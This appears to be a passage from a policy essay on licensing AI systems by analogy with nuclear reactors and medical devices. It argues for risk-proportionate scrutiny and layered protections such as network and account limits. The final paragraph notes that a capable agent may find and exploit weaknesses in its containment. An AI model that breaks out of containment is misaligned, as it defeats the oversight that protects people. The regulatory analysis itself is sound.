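The National Academies' study offers little direct help with general-purpose models because it concentrates on physical systems such as cars and surgical robots. It does cover very large models used inside physical systems, and concluded at the end of 2024 that these models fell short of safety standards, partly because their size made errors almost impossible to trace. The committee also states that it does not advocate broad public trust in safety-critical systems with learned components.

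Requiring prior approval can also cause harm. Patients can die waiting for a good device, and a slow reactor licence can keep a coal plant running. These are reasons to match scrutiny to the danger. The NRC (2026) takes this approach to tools that monitor equipment, giving more scrutiny to those that matter more to safety. A regulator could likewise apply little scrutiny to an AI tool that sorts maintenance records and much more to one that starts an emergency pump.

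Regulators began licensing nuclear reactors without knowing their failure rates, so the lack of failure rates for AI systems is a weaker objection to licensing them than it first appears. The first large probabilistic study of American reactors appeared in 1975, almost two decades after commercial plants began operating. Until then, regulators relied on wide safety margins, several layers of protection, and strong containment buildings in case the other layers failed.

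AI developers can use similar layers of protection, such as limits on which networks and accounts an agent can reach. Engineers can design a reactor's containment building from the physics of heat and pressure, but they have no comparable theory for containing a highly capable agent. Such an agent may find and exploit a weakness in its containment, and federal guidance of October 2026 tells developers to expect this.
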